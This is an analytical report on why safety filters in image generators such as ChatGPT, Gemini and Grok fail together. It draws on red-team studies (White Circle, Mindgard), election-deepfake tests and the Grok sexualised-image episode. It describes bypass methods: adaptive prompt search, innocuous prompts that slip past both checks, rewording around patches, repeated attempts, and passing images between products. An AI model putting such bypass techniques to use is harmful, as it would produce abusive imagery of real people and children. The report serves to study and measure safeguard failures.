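In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) at the AI security company White Circle tested DALL·E 3 and two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. All three products filter prompts and pictures and use an image model trained to avoid prohibited content. Up to 13% of White Circle's prompts produced a picture that human reviewers judged an explicit violation. The main comparison between attack methods covered only nudity.

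These successes prove that some inputs get past every safety layer, but 13% is not a joint miss rate for ordinary harmful requests. The prompts came from an automated search that adapted to the products' responses. Each prompt also had three attempts and counted as a success if any of them worked, so the success rate per attempt was between 4.3% and 13%. On OpenAI's fixed set of adversarial prompts, about 0.9% of attempts with Images 2.0 produced a violating image that went undetected. An adaptive adversary would be expected to succeed more often, but the two tests also used different categories of harm and different graders.

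Earlier attack methods did much worse. Published studies had reported success rates of up to 86% on DALL·E 3, but when White Circle tested older methods on it under stricter criteria, their success rates were close to zero. The results differ partly because companies often block prompts that used to work, and partly because earlier studies relied on poor graders. White Circle compared how two common graders and people judged nudity in pictures from four products. NudeNet, a nudity detector, found 5% to 24% of the violations that people had confirmed. InternVL2, a vision-language model, found 79% to 95% of them, but 65% to 81% of the pictures it flagged were not violations.

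Human review is limited too, because the reviewers belonged to the research team and agreed only moderately on nudity (a score of 0.46 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed even less on violence, self-harm and hate. The moderation setting also matters, because OpenAI may have decided to allow a picture obtained at its lower setting. Kharlapenko and colleagues used that setting only where they say so.

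White Circle contacted the companies before publication and withheld its attack prompts. Neither OpenAI nor Google had yet explained what it planned to do, according to *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (gen-ai.news, 2026), a summary of an October Ars Technica report.

### Mindgard's findings and OpenAI's repairs

In June 2026 the BBC reported, in an article republished by MyJoyOnline, that the British security company Mindgard had found a simple prompt that led ChatGPT to produce gory and sexualised pictures. The prompt did not specify what the pictures should show. Malwarebytes points out that it got past both OpenAI's check on the request and its check on the finished picture.

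This was a joint miss, but a prompt filter had little chance of catching the request because the text looked innocent. For requests like this one, the joint miss rate is the output classifier's miss rate. Adding another prompt filter would hardly help, even if its errors were independent of the other layers' errors.

Why the output check failed is less clear. ChatGPT titled one of the pictures "Grim crime scene aftermath", so some part of the product had evidently identified its subject. The output check may have identified it too and still classified the picture as acceptable. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT forbid extreme gore but make exceptions for artistic, historical and news contexts, among others. If the check applied such an exception too broadly, it failed because of how it applied the policy, not because it couldn't recognise blood.

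Mindgard also found ways around OpenAI's repairs. It had reported a different weakness, involving sexualised images of real people, on 28 January and published it on 19 February, according to Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but by June Mindgard had another approach that worked. Mindgard had reported the newer prompt in May and received only an automated reply. The researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got around the block. OpenAI added more safeguards after the BBC contacted it, but small changes to the prompt still produced pictures the researchers considered worrying.

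The success of new variants suggests that OpenAI's repairs worked mainly on the prompt side. If OpenAI had retrained its output classifier to recognise these pictures, rewording the prompt should have made little difference. OpenAI's statement supports this, since it describes "additional safeguards against this type of prompt". The evidence is not conclusive, because the later pictures may have differed from the earlier ones. The BBC also did not report how many variants failed before one succeeded, which would affect how much the success shows.

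The repair would have looked completely successful on a fixed test set that included the original prompt, even though the underlying weakness remained. White Circle's poor results with older methods suggest that repairs do make attacks harder over time.

In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the prompt Mindgard had used on ChatGPT also worked on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt, but Mindgard said repeated attempts can eventually succeed. If a prompt works one time in ten, for example, five attempts will all fail 59% of the time. A few refusals therefore do not show that a company has fixed a problem. A prompt that has succeeded once may also still fail on most attempts.

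### Election images

Repeating a test months later can show how a product has changed, but usually not why. In spring 2026 and again in October, shortly before the US midterm elections, the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, tested whether six image generators would produce fake election material. In the first round, all six did. Norden and Harris (2026), in *The Second AI Election*, took the results as a sign of how easily users can bypass election safeguards. By the second round, only one company had made real improvements, according to Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*.

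That company was OpenAI. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that ChatGPT occasionally produced realistic fakes in the first round but consistently responded with cartoons in October. OpenAI released Images 2.5 between the two rounds. The cartoons fit OpenAI's results for that version, in which most adversarial political prompts led to a safe picture and relatively few were blocked. OpenAI had identified convincing political deepfakes as a risk of the version's greater realism, so the cartoons may reflect deliberate training, but a rewritten prompt could have the same effect.

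Two other products became more permissive. Gemini's pictures no longer had a visible watermark, though EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) notes that an invisible one remained. Google had removed a safeguard, and no filter had failed. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled. Meta could have changed its policy, filters or image model, but the different result could also be due to chance. If a product refuses a prompt half the time, there is a 25% chance that it will refuse in April and comply in October without any change to the product.

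Testers received a reply from Grok saying that its list of disallowed activities does not include election disinformation. Chatbots' descriptions of their own rules are unreliable, but if this one was correct, Grok's fake election pictures show a permissive policy rather than a failure of several filters.

Results also differed between versions of the same product. In the first round, the slower version of ChatGPT declined to make a fake government memo without a watermark marking it as fictional, while the faster version removed the watermark on request. By October, the faster version drew a cartoon of the memo and the slower one refused outright. Test results for one version may therefore be a poor guide to how another behaves.

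Some products altered a request instead of refusing it. Runway, for example, drew a scene of apparent ballot tampering but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. When the testers gave that picture to Gemini, it put the ballots back. Runway's safeguard had worked for its own output but offered no protection once the picture left the product. Ahmed suggests a refusal may sometimes be better. A user who can move a picture between products only needs each company's safeguards to miss that company's part of the task, and no single company can measure the joint miss rate for that combination.

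### The Grok image-editing episode

The largest public incident of 2026 is weak evidence that filters fail together. In January, users of the social network X used Grok to turn photographs of people into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at about 3 million images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that showed children. On 14 January, X restricted the image-editing feature, but paying users still had access to the tool.

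Three million images in 11 days is about 190 a minute. It seems unlikely that so many people found inputs that happened to defeat several working filters. A news report from the previous month, *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis*, called Grok a "notable exception" among mainstream chatbots, most of which do not usually allow sexually explicit images. Axios quotes Grok's terms of service as warning that suggestive input may lead to responses involving sexual situations or violence. In 2024, Michigan Public had already reported that other mainstream image generators had stronger guardrails than Grok, and that ChatGPT refused to draw someone stuffing a ballot drop box.

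Permissive policy is therefore the most likely explanation for many of the sexualised images of adults. It is a weaker explanation for the images of real people who had not consented, and it cannot explain the images of children. The checks against those must have failed or been missing, but the public evidence does not show which. X's response doesn't show which either, because restricting a feature reduces harmful output whatever the original cause.

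According to the December report, ChatGPT and Gemini both had guardrails meant to block harmful images, yet users could still turn photographs of women into bikini pictures. This is better evidence of joint failure than most of the Grok images, because the companies were at least trying to prevent such results. However, a filter trained to detect nudity may treat a bikini as acceptable, which would make it the wrong check for an image that is harmful because the woman did not consent.

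The same difficulty affects pictures of politicians. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre, asked six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology executives and other well-known people at a protest. Columbia Journalism Review describes the companies' restrictions as a patchwork. If a product draws all of them, its filters may be very weak, or its developer may allow users to depict public figures. A tester has to compare such pictures with the policy in force on the day of the test before counting them as misses.

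### What incident reports leave out

Publicly reported incidents are mostly failures, because successful blocks are rarely news. In one exception, cited by Greene et al. (2025), OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the main candidates in the month before the 2024 US election. This shows that the safeguards were active, but the miss rate can't be calculated without the number of requests that got through. Many of the rejected requests may also have been harmless.

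The people who report failures have their own reasons for looking for them. Mindgard sells security testing, and White Circle's paper promotes a method it developed. Their pictures are still real, but these interests affect which results become public. Testers seldom publish all their failed attempts, and companies seldom disclose every attack that worked on their products.

A company can also retrain a classifier, alter its policy or replace the image model without notice between a researcher's test and a reader's attempt to repeat it. Villa and colleagues' map of DALL·E 3 describes the stack at the time of their experiments and does not cover later changes. Outside tests are more useful when the tester gives the date, mode and moderation setting, sends each prompt several times, and reports refusals as well as successes. Such tests would give a failure rate for the whole product, but not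 φ.

Incident counts are a poor guide to φ because large products would produce many failures even if their layers were independent. Suppose OpenAI's services receive 4 million harmful requests a week, one for every thousand images they produce, and two layers each miss 1% of the requests. If the layers fail independently, 400 violative images will get through every week. If φ is 0.4, about 16,000 will. Journalists could publish only a small fraction of the images in either case.
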